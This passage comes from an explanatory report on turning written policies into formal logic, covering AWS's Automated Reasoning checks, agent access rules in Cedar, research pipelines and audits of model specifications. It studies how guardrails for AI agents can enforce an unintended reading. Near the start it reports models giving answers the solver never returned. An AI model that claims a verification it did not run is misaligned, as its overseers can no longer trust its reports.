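The researchers told the models to write such assumptions as explicit logical statements, which ought to make them visible. But the models often added assumptions that had no basis in the clause. One clause required the parties only to return materials on request, but the model translating it added rules about what was permitted and which duties would outlast the agreement.

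Adding an assumption is different from choosing a reading, because a clause with only one meaning may still not address the point. Either can lead the solver to report that the agreement guarantees something it does not. Unlike the choice of reading in the contractor rule, though, an added assumption may have its own line, which makes it easier to correct because a lawyer can strike that line out.

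People also disagree about what counts as an added assumption. Two annotators gave the same label to 81% of the examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether the clause alone supported the claim. In one example, an agreement covers all disclosed information, whatever the form of disclosure. The researchers decided this does not establish that the agreement may cover spoken information. A lawyer could reasonably say it obviously does. A stricter standard finds more missing assumptions, so the figure of 71 partly reflects the standard the researchers chose.

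In one version of the test, Wang and colleagues told the models to reach an answer by running the solver on the formulas. All five sometimes gave an answer that the solver did not return when the researchers ran it themselves. The rate ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid inputs. The models' answers were still more accurate overall than the solver's. Claude's matched the researchers' labels 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% when the solver worked from Claude's formulas. A company that used the models' answers would get better results on average, but could not rely on a formal check having taken place.

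## What commercial policy-checking services report

Wang and colleagues found that models told to rely on a solver sometimes gave answers the solver had not returned. A commercial service can prevent this by running the solver itself, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does in Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025. AWS has published test results and documents each step in detail, so readers can trace how a product that companies already use handles an ambiguous sentence.

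### Two translations, checked differently

The service translates prose into logic at two points. When a customer uploads a policy document, a language model turns it into a policy model made up of variables and rules. This normally happens once. Each time the customer's chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into claims about the same variables, and a solver tests the claims against the rules.

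Bayless and colleagues have three models independently translate each chatbot answer into premises (the facts of the person's situation) and a conclusion (what the chatbot says follows). For each claim of the form "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion", a solver checks which of the three translations support it, and the fraction that do is the claim's confidence score. If two models translate an answer about the park as "the visitor cannot enter" and the third as "the visitor can enter", the first claim scores 2/3 and the second 1/3.

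The customer sets a threshold for this score, and the paper's default is 3/3. If a claim scores below the threshold, the service reports "translation ambiguous". According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, this result contains up to two competing translations and up to two scenarios that show how they differ in practice. The scenarios serve the same purpose as the witnesses for the contractor rule.

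Despite its name, the result often has causes other than a double meaning. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a policy model with two variables for length of service, `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, where the language models translating the input use different ones. In another example, one language model writes 5% as 5 and another writes it as 0.05. Some inputs, such as "Can they take leave?", are ambiguous, and AWS recommends that the application ask the user to clarify them.

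A customer who sees this result too often can lower the threshold, so that claims with less agreement also get a verdict. AWS calls this a last resort because it lets more wrong translations through, and recommends improving the variable descriptions instead.

The policy document gets no such comparison. A model translates each span of text and repairs any malformed formula. A program then checks for variables that no rule uses, and a solver checks for contradictory rules. The quality report that customers now receive also lists unused values, such as a type of leave that no rule mentions, and groups of rules that share no variables. These are structural faults, and the contractor rule has none of them under either reading. Finding any other fault depends on the customer's review, which is optional.

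A reported conflict at least draws attention to a choice. In AWS's example, one rule makes every full-time employee eligible for leave and another excludes anyone with six months' service or less. AWS suggests merging them into one rule that grants leave to full-time employees with more than six months' service. This assumes the waiting period applies to full-time staff, but only the company can say whether it meant to exempt them.

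### Full confidence in the wrong reading

Suppose the policy author meant reading 2 of the contractor rule, under which a signed agreement is enough by itself, but the first translation used reading 1. An employee asks the company's chatbot whether they can share a record with a contractor who has signed, although no manager has approved, and the chatbot says no.

All three models translate this exchange into the same premises, that the contractor has signed and no manager has approved, and the same conclusion, that the employee does not share the record. The confidence score is therefore 1.0. The conclusion follows from the formula for reading 1, so the service returns "valid". AWS recommends showing the user a valid answer and logging the rules behind it as mathematically verifiable proof. A company that does this has a logged proof of an answer that its policy does not support. Under the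 author's reading, the result would have been "satisfiable", the service's term for a claim that is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it.

The score of 1.0 means three models agreed on what the chatbot's answer meant. They all expressed it in the variables of the same policy model, and none of them translated the contractor rule. A fourth model or a stricter threshold would not have changed the verdict.

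The opposite mistake occurs when the author meant reading 1 but the policy model contains reading 2. The chatbot's "no" is then correct, but the service returns "satisfiable" along with a scenario in which the employee shares the record. An application can pass such feedback to the chatbot and have it revise the answer. Bayless and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, and after three rounds the share of answers that the service judged valid had risen from 10.8% to 43.9%. Because the chatbot revises its answers to agree with the policy model, any unintended reading in that model will tend to spread to the answers.

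### Fewer false approvals and fewer accepted answers

Bayless and colleagues tested the whole process, without human review, on questions about short policy documents. They started with correct answers that hold only under stated conditions, then created wrong ones by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions. They also added questions that the documents don't answer. This gave 349 valid items and 173 others. The published counts add up to three times as many decisions, presumably because the team ran each item three times.

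Their main measure is soundness, which they define as one minus the share of all samples that are false approvals. A false approval is a verdict of "valid" on an answer that is not valid. Recall is the share of valid answers that the service approves. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,047) | False approvals (of 519) | Soundness | Recall | Share of approvals that were false |
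|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation of each answer | 332 | 22 | 98.6% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 213 | 21 | 98.7% | 20.3% | 9.0% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 163 | 13 | 99.2% | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 304 | 26 | 98.3% | 29.0% | 7.9% |
| RefChecker, an existing fact-checking method | 917 | 245 | 84.4% | 87.6% | 21.1% |

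Requiring all three translations to agree prevented nine false approvals but also blocked 169 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the answers that don't pass. If a human expert handles them, a false rejection takes up a few minutes, whereas a false approval may lead to a lawsuit. Bayless and colleagues chose their settings with regulated industries in mind. A company whose chatbot has to answer most customers without help could hardly use a checker that approves fewer than one valid answer in six. Running three models also costs more and contributes to a delay of 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

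Soundness is a lenient measure because its denominator includes every answer the service rejects. A checker that rejected everything would score 100%, and one that approved everything would still score 67% on this test. The 99.2% score is therefore not the chance that an approved answer is right. Cross-checking did not reduce the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 6.2% with one translation and 7.4% with three that agreed. That difference is too small to show that cross-checking makes approvals less reliable.

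AWS's advertising is easy to misunderstand in a similar way. AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the figure in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). The paper defines accuracy as the share of all verdicts that are right, which was 42.7% at the strictest setting. If "detecting correct responses" means recognising valid answers, the matching figure is the recall of 15.6%. Only soundness was near 99% at that setting, and the advertisements probably refer to that.

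The test provides little evidence about silent disambiguation because it does not measure what the service does with a policy sentence that supports two answers. Each item has a single right label, and the researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones. A misread policy could have caused some of the 13 remaining false approvals, since the counts cover both translations, but the paper does not break them down by cause.

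### What a reviewer of the rules can see

Customers can inspect the first translation in several ways, including reading the rules in SMT-LIB or in structured English. Fixed templates produce the English, so no language model can distort the wording at that stage. Bayless and colleagues consider this a strong safeguard if someone reviews every rule carefully. Their translation of a 274-page document had 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

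Since February 2026, reviewers have also been able to trace rules back to the source document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). The service produces a fidelity report, which breaks the document into short statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. The report gives each rule an accuracy score between 0 and 1, with a justification. AWS designed the report for experts who don't read logic. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* suggests sharing the report with the people who wrote the document so they can confirm that the rules capture their intent.

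Asking the policy author is the right idea. For the contractor rule, though, the author might see only their own sentence, a link to a rule and a high score. That score would be correct for either formula, because both are fair renderings of the sentence. The report would help more if the service happened to split the sentence into statements such as "A manager must approve every shared record". That statement is true only under reading 1, so an author who meant reading 2 could object to it.

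Tests come closer to exposing the choice. A customer can write a question, an answer and the verdict they expect. Customers who test the signed contractor without a manager's approval will find out which reading the rules contain, but those who have never noticed the second grouping have no particular reason to test that case. The service can also have a solver generate scenarios from the rules, which the customer then marks as right or wrong. Because the solver has only one formula, it cannot target the two combinations, out of eight, on which the readings differ, though it may produce one by chance.

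One optional step does have a model look for ambiguity. AWS suggests that customers with complicated documents first have a language model of their choice rewrite them as clear rules, and it supplies two prompts for this. The longer prompt includes an instruction to list unclear, incomplete or contradictory statements separately, and AWS advises customers to read that list before they upload anything. Su and Cardie's results suggest that a model asked in this way will find many ambiguities it would not otherwise have mentioned.

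The shorter prompt may make the problem worse. It asks for clear, precise, mutually consistent if-then rules and gives the model no place to report doubts. A model that follows it has to pick one grouping for the contractor rule. The customer then uploads the rewritten text, and the fidelity report compares the formal rules with that text instead of the original policy. AWS tells customers to check the rewritten version against the original, but a reviewer who finds the chosen grouping natural will probably accept it.

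Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 3*, an AWS guide for start-ups, say that a team can go from a compliance document to checking live answers in 30 minutes. That may be realistic for a short document with clear rules, but reviewers needed far longer in the one case study that Bayless and colleagues describe.

### An airline's refund policy

For this study, Bayless and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy twice. The service produced the first version without human help. For the second, people spent several person-hours using the review tools to revise the rules.

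They found several ambiguities. The policy has a provision for deaths before the day of travel, for example, but it was unclear what happens if the death occurs on the day itself. The most notable was a clause under which passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. It does not say whether this applies only to passengers who decide not to fly. Let *d* stand for such a delay, *t* for having travelled and *r* for being entitled to a refund:

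- Reading A: d → r
- Reading B: d ∧ ¬t → r

A passenger who waits five hours and then takes the flight gets a refund under reading A but nothing from this clause under reading B. The drafters specified elsewhere in the document when a refund depends on not having travelled, so they may have left the condition out here on purpose, or they may have forgotten it.

The service's checks exposed a different problem in the same policy. The document begins by saying that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, and only later lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding. The first translation turned both statements into unconditional rules. When a test answer said that a passenger who had been denied boarding could get a refund, the service returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules. This kind of conflict would not reveal which reading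 of the five-hour clause the translation chose, because the general rule concerns only people who didn't travel and is therefore compatible with either reading for the passenger who waited and flew.

The researchers compared the two formalizations on 62 test items, which were statements from the policy and questions and answers written by a language model and three people. After the review, false approvals fell from 2 to 0, and approvals of valid answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. Only about a third of the items were held out. The reviewers could have run the rest while revising the rules, so the improvement may partly reflect fitting the rules to the test. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, zero false approvals in 62 items would be compatible with an underlying false-approval rate of almost 5%, which would fall well short of the 99% soundness that Bayless and colleagues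 aim for.

The study shows more convincingly that people who read the rules closely will find ambiguities in them, but it doesn't show that they resolved those ambiguities correctly. The researchers collected the policy and decided on the expected verdicts by hand, and they don't report asking Ryanair what the five-hour clause means, so the perfect score measures agreement with their own interpretation. They make the same point in their conclusion, writing that "only humans with authority can provide the definitive interpretation" of what a policy intended.

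### A button labelled "Resolve ambiguities"

In June 2026, AWS added a feature that seems at odds with that statement. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes an automatic process for customers who often get the "translation ambiguous" result. A customer opens the policy model, chooses "Resolve ambiguities", reviews the proposed changes and accepts them.

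As documented, the feature changes only the descriptions of variables and the definitions of types (the lists of values that a variable can take), which is less than its name suggests. It is meant to make chatbot answers easier to translate consistently. It does not change the rules, so a policy model that contains reading 2 of the contractor rule will still contain it afterwards. Nor could the process detect that ambiguity, because its input is the policy model alone, without the source document.

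If a customer runs "Resolve ambiguities" and then sees few ambiguous results, the models are interpreting the chatbot's answers the same way more often. The customer could easily mistake this for a sign that the policy itself has become unambiguous.

Changing a description can also change what a policy requires. To show how to improve a description by hand, AWS replaces "How long the employee has worked in months" with a longer text that begins by defining the variable as the number of complete months of continuous employment. Suppose the handbook grants parental leave after "12 months of service", and an employee worked for six months, left, and has now been back for eight. This employee can count 14 months under the old description but only eight under the new one, and so becomes ineligible even though the rule hasn't changed. If the automatic process proposed such a description, a customer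 who accepted it would be choosing one reading of the policy.

AWS leaves the decision to the customer, so the process is formally consistent with what Bayless and colleagues say about authority. But the documentation describes a review of proposed changes, not of competing meanings. It does not mention showing the customer an alternative description or an example of an employee whose eligibility depends on the change, although the service already generates such examples when models disagree about a chatbot's answer.

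A second process, introduced at the same time, gives more weight to the author's intention. The customer supplies tests with expected results, and the system works out which policy changes would make them pass. An author can specify which reading they mean by including the returning employee as a test case.

AWS would find it harder to cross-check the first translation in this way, because three translations of a whole document would probably use different variables, whereas all translations of a chatbot's answer share the policy model's vocabulary. But customers can already define the variables themselves before they upload a document, much as Hall and Eiers did for the dialysis machine. They could then upload the same document several times and use their own solver to compare the resulting rules. They would still miss any reading that the translator rarely chooses, as with all repeated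 translation.

### Access rules for agents

Automated Reasoning checks only reports its findings and leaves any response to the customer's application. AWS's AgentCore service enforces its rules directly by controlling which tools an AI agent (a model that acts by operating other software) may use, such as a tool that issues refunds. Customers can write the rules in plain English, and the service converts them into Cedar, a language for access rules, or, since August 2026, a second language called Dogwood.

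Cedar rules either permit or forbid an action. Cedar blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that permit it. The translator of the contractor rule therefore has to choose more than the grouping, because "only if" leaves open whether the conditions are sufficient for sharing. If the translator writes a rule that permits sharing when the conditions hold, they are sufficient unless another rule forbids sharing. If the translator instead writes a rule that forbids sharing when the conditions fail, that rule alone doesn't allow any sharing.

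AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns customers about the pattern in the contractor rule. It gives "Allow when A or B and C" as an example of unclear logic and tells authors to add brackets. The advice is sound and takes almost no effort to follow, but it helps only authors who recognise the pattern when they write it.

The same page shows how hard that is. One of the examples it offers as a model lets insurance agents change a customer's coverage if its type is "liability or collision and the policy is active", which has the form "A or B and C". According to the page, this requires an active policy for both types of coverage. If "and" binds more tightly than "or", an agent could also update liability coverage on a lapsed policy. Hardly any reader would choose that meaning, because "liability or collision" clearly reads as a list of types. Whoever wrote the example presumably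 didn't notice the second meaning, and a customer's own rules won't always have such an obvious default.

AWS also checks the generated rules for faults, such as permitting every request, permitting none, or containing a condition that no request can satisfy. Neither reading of the contractor rule has any of these faults. The page says that each English rule is translated into Cedar and that customers then verify that the result matches what they wanted. It does not describe showing them alternative readings, so they would have to find the grouping in the Cedar code themselves. Missing it can do more harm than it would with a chatbot, because under reading 2 an agent could send the record to the contractor, whereas an employee still decides whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

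### Greenlight

AWS previewed Greenlight, a broader service for agents, at its annual conference in December 2026. Customers can write its rules themselves. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they can also have a model draft the rules from company documents. *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on the launch from Computertrends, adds that Greenlight also studies agents' past behavior and proposes rules that nobody had written down. Greenlight then searches the possible combinations of tool calls for one that breaks a rule and, if it finds one, shows it to the customer. If it finds none, it has proved that the agent stays within the rules, and it blocks any action that would violate them.

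Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation". This is true of a formula, but not of the step from a company's documents to the formula. Garman's colleague Shawn Bice described the proof more accurately when he said, according to Computertrends, that it covers only the rules and the system that the organisation has specified.

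At the launch, Bice gave the example of an airline that tells its agents never to leave a passenger stranded. To formalize that rule, someone has to decide whether a passenger with a seat on the next day's flight counts as stranded, and whether it matters if they have a hotel room. Much of this is vagueness rather than ambiguity, but the proof still holds only for the definition the translator chose.

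Garman justified the product by pointing out that small errors add up. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. Small errors in translating the rules add up in the same way.

Pogorelec reports that Greenlight flags conflicting rules and unapproved ways of gaining access, and shows customers which scenarios and tool calls a change would block. The list of blocked calls can help an author catch a mistranslated rule. If the author meant reading 2 but the draft contains reading 1, the list may include sharing a record with a contractor who has signed, and the author can object. But if the draft is looser than the author intended, the list won't include the call they should worry about, because the rule doesn't block it.

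## Written rules for AI agents and models

Several research groups have also built pipelines that turn instructions for AI agents into enforceable rules. Their papers describe the translation in enough detail to show who resolves ambiguities and whether the policy author is told.

### Checks that either reading passes

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, the access-rule language that AgentCore also uses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules, and two "critics" check them. The first is a program that looks for syntax errors, terms outside the fixed vocabulary, contradictions and vacuous rules. The second calls Gemini 2.5 Flash twice to judge whether the rules match the meaning of the text. Either reading of the contractor rule could pass both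 critics. Their objections go back to Gemini 3 Pro, and the paper describes no step for telling the person who wrote the policy about other readings.

The writer and the judges are all Gemini models, so they may default to the same reading. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns that agreement within one model family does not show that written rules are unambiguous. Mondl and colleagues' evaluation would not expose a shared mistake either. They replayed recorded agent runs and treated a higher share of blocked runs as evidence that the rules covered more of the policy. A stricter reading blocks more runs, so it scores better even if no one intended it.

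*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. Users can write the rules themselves or have a language model translate them from a written policy. After a translation, one check tests whether every requirement in the text has a formal rule, and another tests whether every rule has a passage in the text that justifies it. The contractor rule would pass both checks under either reading.

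Palumbo and colleagues say that a failed check may come from an ambiguity in the source policy rather than a translation error, and that in both cases the Datalog must be revised before use. They don't say who should choose the meaning or that anyone should correct the original sentence, and an ambiguity that passes the checks gets no attention.

One of their own examples contains a choice that a reader could miss even after carefully comparing the rule with the sentence. The requirement forbids sending information outside the organisation if the message "is influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive data". The Datalog rule has one condition for each part of this sentence. But under a separate definition, a message carries sensitive data if it depends on anything that does, and the system assumes that whatever a model writes depends on everything in its input. An email containing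 only "Done" therefore counts as carrying sensitive data if the agent had a secret file in its input when it wrote the email, though it would not in the more ordinary sense of "carries". The broader definition is a sensible precaution, but a policy author would find it only by reading the definitions, as with the week in the lorry drivers' rule.

### A model as arbiter

A pipeline can also look for ambiguities explicitly and still settle them without asking the author. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model turns a safety request into a Python function and a list of logical statements. The pipeline then uses a second prompt to find ambiguities in the request and errors in the statements. A user can answer the resulting questions, but if no user is available, a model chooses the interpretations most plausible in context.

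The published prompt for settling these questions tells the model to "act as an arbiter". The model must give a decision and a short justification for each ambiguity, then compile the decisions into a final list of requirements. The prompt has fields for the user's request, a description of the agent and the list of ambiguities, but none for a user's answers.

This leaves a written record, which most translators don't provide. Someone who read "Decision: a manager must approve every time" could object. But the prompt doesn't require the model to state the reading it rejected, and the paper doesn't describe showing the record to anyone when the system runs by itself. A program verifier then tries to prove that the Python function satisfies the logical conditions, which now include the arbiter's decisions. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of this proof depends on the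 user checking that the conditions reflect their intent.

The arbiter, like the model that rewrote the dialysis requirements, has little evidence of what the user wants beyond the ambiguous text. The agent's description may help with some questions, such as which of two databases a word refers to, but it is unlikely to show whether a company wants a manager to approve every shared record.

### What a reviewer approves

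In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) place the review before the policy is written. A model first proposes a vocabulary, a map of which sentences govern which actions, and a formal condition for each requirement. A reviewer approves or rejects these pieces. A program then uses the approved pieces to work out which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny, and a verifier checks that the finished Cedar policy complies.

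Vatsa and colleagues' main example is a musician's app in which band members may download the tracks of an album. If the vocabulary gives each user a role such as "band member", a member of any band can download the tracks. If it lists the members of each band, only members of the band that made the album can. Vatsa and colleagues say that no later check can detect that the first version is wrong, so the reviewer has to catch the error in the vocabulary.

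The system also asks the reviewer to resolve one kind of ambiguity, which arises when a document lists ways an action is allowed but doesn't say whether the list is complete. Allen's sales section has the same ambiguity.

For other ambiguities, the reviewer sees only one proposal. The contractor rule is one sentence, so the system would probably treat it as one condition and show a plain-English version of the formula beside it. A reviewer who had never noticed the second grouping could approve either formula. The reviewer may also be another model, in which case the policy author need not be involved. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

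They did compare the system's policies with reference policies for 200 written requirements. The system finished 197 policies, all of which passed their own checks, but 19 (9.6%) did not allow exactly the same requests as the reference. In all 19 cases the approved target was wrong, and in 17 it required the policy to allow something that the reference denies. Passing the checks gave false assurance in these cases, though they include mistranslations as well as ambiguities. A defensible second reading would also have counted as an error. Real documents may produce more such cases, since a model wrote these requirements from structured specifications, which made them unusually explicit.

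| Pipeline | Formal language | Who settles an ambiguity | What the author learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondl and colleagues | Cedar | The model that writes the rules, subject to the judging models | Nothing about other readings |
| Miculicich and colleagues | Python with logical conditions | The user, or a model acting as arbiter | The questions, if the author is the user and is available |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Datalog | The translator, or whoever revises the rules after a failed check | Not specified |
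| Vatsa and colleagues | Cedar | A reviewer, either a person or a model | One proposed version of each piece, if the author is the reviewer |

### Constitutions and model specifications

These pipelines handle rules for particular agents. AI companies also write documents about how a general-purpose model should behave in any conversation, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. They use these documents to guide training and evaluate the results.

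Nobody appears to have published a translation of one of these documents into logic. The closest work is an audit in prose by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. To their knowledge, it is the first to search the text of a model specification directly for inconsistencies. They chose not to use logic because they expected a translation to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must", as well as defaults and exceptions.

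The researchers split the August 2026 release of the Model Spec into 405 rules in English, each with the situation in which it applies and the behavior it calls for. They grouped related rules of equal authority, because the document already determines which rule prevails when authority differs. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group for conflicts. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation, argue that no response could satisfy both rules, and explain why the surrounding text did not resolve the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without these requirements, the model reported 221 conflicts, of which only three were valid.

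Even though the rules stayed in English, it was still necessary to choose between readings. In one confirmed conflict, a user asks for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. Under one rule, for "questions about fundamental human rights violations", the assistant should clearly state that such violations are wrong. Under another, it should not impose a point of view on creative work. The rules conflict if "questions" means issues, but if it means things users ask, the first rule doesn't apply, because a request for a monologue is not a question.

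Another confirmed conflict depends on what "may" means. A parent describes putting their child at risk and says, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." Under one rule, the assistant "may" follow norms of politeness, and another rule forbids flattery. An assistant can withhold the reassurance without breaking either rule, because a permission is not an obligation. The paper defines a conflict as a case with no acceptable response, so this is arguably not one. It would be a conflict in a logic that treats permitting and forbidding the same act as a contradiction. Anyone doing a formal audit would have had to state which definition they were using.

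Xie and colleagues reported all five conflicts from the prose audit to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began internal discussions.

### An illustration from the Model Spec

The following example illustrates how a formal audit of such a document could depend on how its text is interpreted. It does not report a defect found in the Model Spec.

When a user wants a text edited or translated, the assistant should leave alone any aspect "that the user or developer didn't ask to be changed". The developer is whoever built the application that the user is typing into. Let *c* mean that the assistant changes some aspect of the text, *u* that the user asked for that change, and *d* that the developer asked for it. The sentence has two readings:

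- Reading A: c → u ∨ d (one request is enough)
- Reading B: c → u ∧ d (both have to ask)

The phrase "the user or developer didn't ask" can mean that neither of them asked (Reading A) or that at least one of them didn't (Reading B).

The same section tells the assistant to help developers and users "by following explicit instructions". If nobody has asked for the opposite, this becomes (u ∨ d) → c.

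| User asked | Developer asked | Reading A | Reading B | Instruction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | permits the change | permits the change | requires the change |
| yes | no | permits the change | forbids the change | requires the change |
| no | yes | permits the change | forbids the change | requires the change |
| no | no | forbids the change | forbids the change | requires nothing |

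Under reading A, the two rules never conflict. Under reading B, they conflict whenever only the user or only the developer has asked. For example, if a user asks for help with the spelling in an essay and the developer's instructions don't mention spelling, the assistant must both correct the spelling and leave it alone. Both rules have the same level of authority, so the document's ranking does not resolve the conflict. An ordinary consistency check would miss this conflict, as it would the one in the two-rule policy on customer records.

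Hardly anyone would choose reading B, which would forbid most of the editing that users request. The conflict is also a reason to reject it, since the drafters presumably did not mean to contradict themselves within one section. But a translator that always chose the reading without a conflict would hide real conflicts, such as the one over customer records that arises when the author means reading 1 of the contractor rule.

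### How models interpret the same principles

Other researchers have looked for unclear passages by having several models apply the same document. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the Model Spec and asked them whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. The three together had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

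Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 found no false statements in it and judged it compliant. Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a user wanted a relative's account of the Holocaust rewritten in slang, and the judges disagreed about which of two principles should prevail.

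These disagreements are mostly about how much a broad term covers or how to weigh competing principles, not about sentences with two distinct meanings. The researchers also wrote the requests to force a choice between values, so the agreement rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary conversations instead. The study adapted 56 rules from an earlier Claude constitution and had five open models judge whether responses complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. This is a low threshold for disagreement, since a single unreliable judge is enough to meet it.

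He and colleagues also instructed each model to interpret a rule broadly, then narrowly. For conversations where the verdict changed, they checked which verdict the model had given without either instruction. On average, all five models matched the broad interpretation more often, but the strength of this tendency varied by model, and for some rules most models matched the narrow one more often. A developer who replaced the judging model could therefore change what a rule means in practice without editing its text.

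Such judgments can shape how a model behaves. In constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced, a model criticizes draft responses using a written principle and later judges which of two responses follows a principle better. Developers then train a model on the results. He and colleagues point out that a model applying "minimize harm" might count only physical harm in one case and include emotional harm in another. The interpretation is not recorded in a formula that a reviewer could inspect.

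He and colleagues could often reduce disagreement by telling the judges which principle of legal interpretation to follow. But as with repeated translation, the judges can all agree on a meaning the drafters did not intend.

### Rules that call for judgment

These documents rely on models to use judgment, and much of their text would be poorly suited to a solver. According to Xie and colleagues, the Model Spec contains hard boundaries, defaults for when nobody has stated a preference, and guidance for weighing gray areas. It also begins with general goals, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says are not direct instructions to the model. Anthropic describes its January 2026 constitution as mostly explaining why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Turning guidance on gray areas into a formula would add precision that the text doesn't have,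 as replacing "promptly" with "within 24 hours" did.

Even a default can lose part of its meaning when translated into logic. The Model Spec says that code meant for use "should typically be executable". One of the five confirmed conflicts arises when a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. Fixing the error changes something the user didn't ask to change, while leaving it means returning code that won't run. A formula that always required executable code would create a conflict here, but "typically" may allow the assistant to leave the error alone.

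So a complete formal audit is realistic only for the firm rules. But many of the other rules still contain conditions that their drafters meant in one particular way. For example, whoever drafted the sentence about edits did not want the assistant to judge whether one request is enough. For such rules, an auditor could formalize only the conditions under which they apply, use a solver to find situations where two of them apply at once, and leave people to decide whether the rules conflict.

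Judgment also works better when someone can review it. He and colleagues accept that open-ended wording can be worthwhile in law despite its drawbacks, because judges explain their interpretations and higher courts can overrule them. They found no comparable safeguard in the training of AI models.

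## Methods that put the choice back to the author

A translator could ask the policy author what a rule means before anyone relies on the formula, whereas courts usually settle the meaning only after someone has disputed it. The translator would first have to work out what to ask. When repeated translations disagreed, Hall and Eiers's system rewrote the text until the translations agreed. Several other methods keep the competing formulas and use them to find the decision the author still has to make.

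### Ordering the candidates by strength

Acar and Goldweber have a language model write several formulas for the same sentence, and a solver arranges them by strength. One formula is stronger than another if it allows only some of the cases that the other allows. For the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, their example has four candidates:

- Token: every request uses mutual TLS (an encrypted connection on which both sides present certificates) and carries a signed token for payments.
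- Allowlist: every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved network address.
- TLS: every request uses mutual TLS.
- Credential: every request has a valid credential of some kind.

Token and Allowlist are both stronger than TLS, and TLS is stronger than Credential. Neither Token nor Allowlist is stronger than the other, since a request can carry a token without coming from an approved address, and vice versa.

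The method then runs two searches. The first search starts from the strongest formulas and moves down to the weakest ones that still guarantee the statement. A company that enforces one of these can be sure of complying. The second starts from the weakest formulas and moves up to the strongest ones that the statement guarantees, which a customer can rely on.

Each step compares a stronger formula *u* with a weaker formula *v*. Moving down from *u* to *v* adds the cases v ∧ ¬u, so the search must check whether those cases still satisfy the statement. Moving up from *v* to *u* adds the requirement v → u, so the search must check whether the statement guarantees it. A solver can compute both formulas, but it cannot compare them with an English sentence. A language model therefore answers each question five times, and the search moves only if most answers are "yes".

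The result depends on the context. Suppose the service must have two independent layers of protection. Token and Allowlist each provide two, and weakening either to TLS would leave only one, so the downward search stops at both. The upward search reaches TLS and stops, because the statement doesn't require a token in particular or an allowlist in particular. The undecided cases are those that satisfy TLS but neither of the other two:

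TLS ∧ ¬Token ∧ ¬Allowlist

Acar and Goldweber call this formula the ambiguity residue. Here it raises the question of whether the second layer must be a token or an allowlist, or whether any other independent layer is enough. If no case satisfies the residue, the context has settled the meaning. This happens when the service handles card payments on an open network. No allowlist can cover all legitimate traffic there, and the card industry's rules require payment-specific authorization, so both searches end at Token.

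The question about the second layer is arguably about how general the rule is. The double meaning is clearer in a third context, a trusted internal network. Any credential is enough there, but "all requests must be authenticated" could apply to the service at all times or only to requests that arrive. The residue then contains a newly installed service that checks no credentials and has not yet received any requests. It complies under the second meaning until someone connects it to the network.

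### Twenty safe selections

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for configuring AWS cloud services, using Claude Opus 4.6 to write the formulas and answer the questions. The candidate formulas were all equivalent for 44 of the rules, and the other 20 made up the main test. The researchers deployed complying and violating configurations to AWS to establish what each rule actually allows. They counted a selected formula as unsafe if it accepted a violating configuration.

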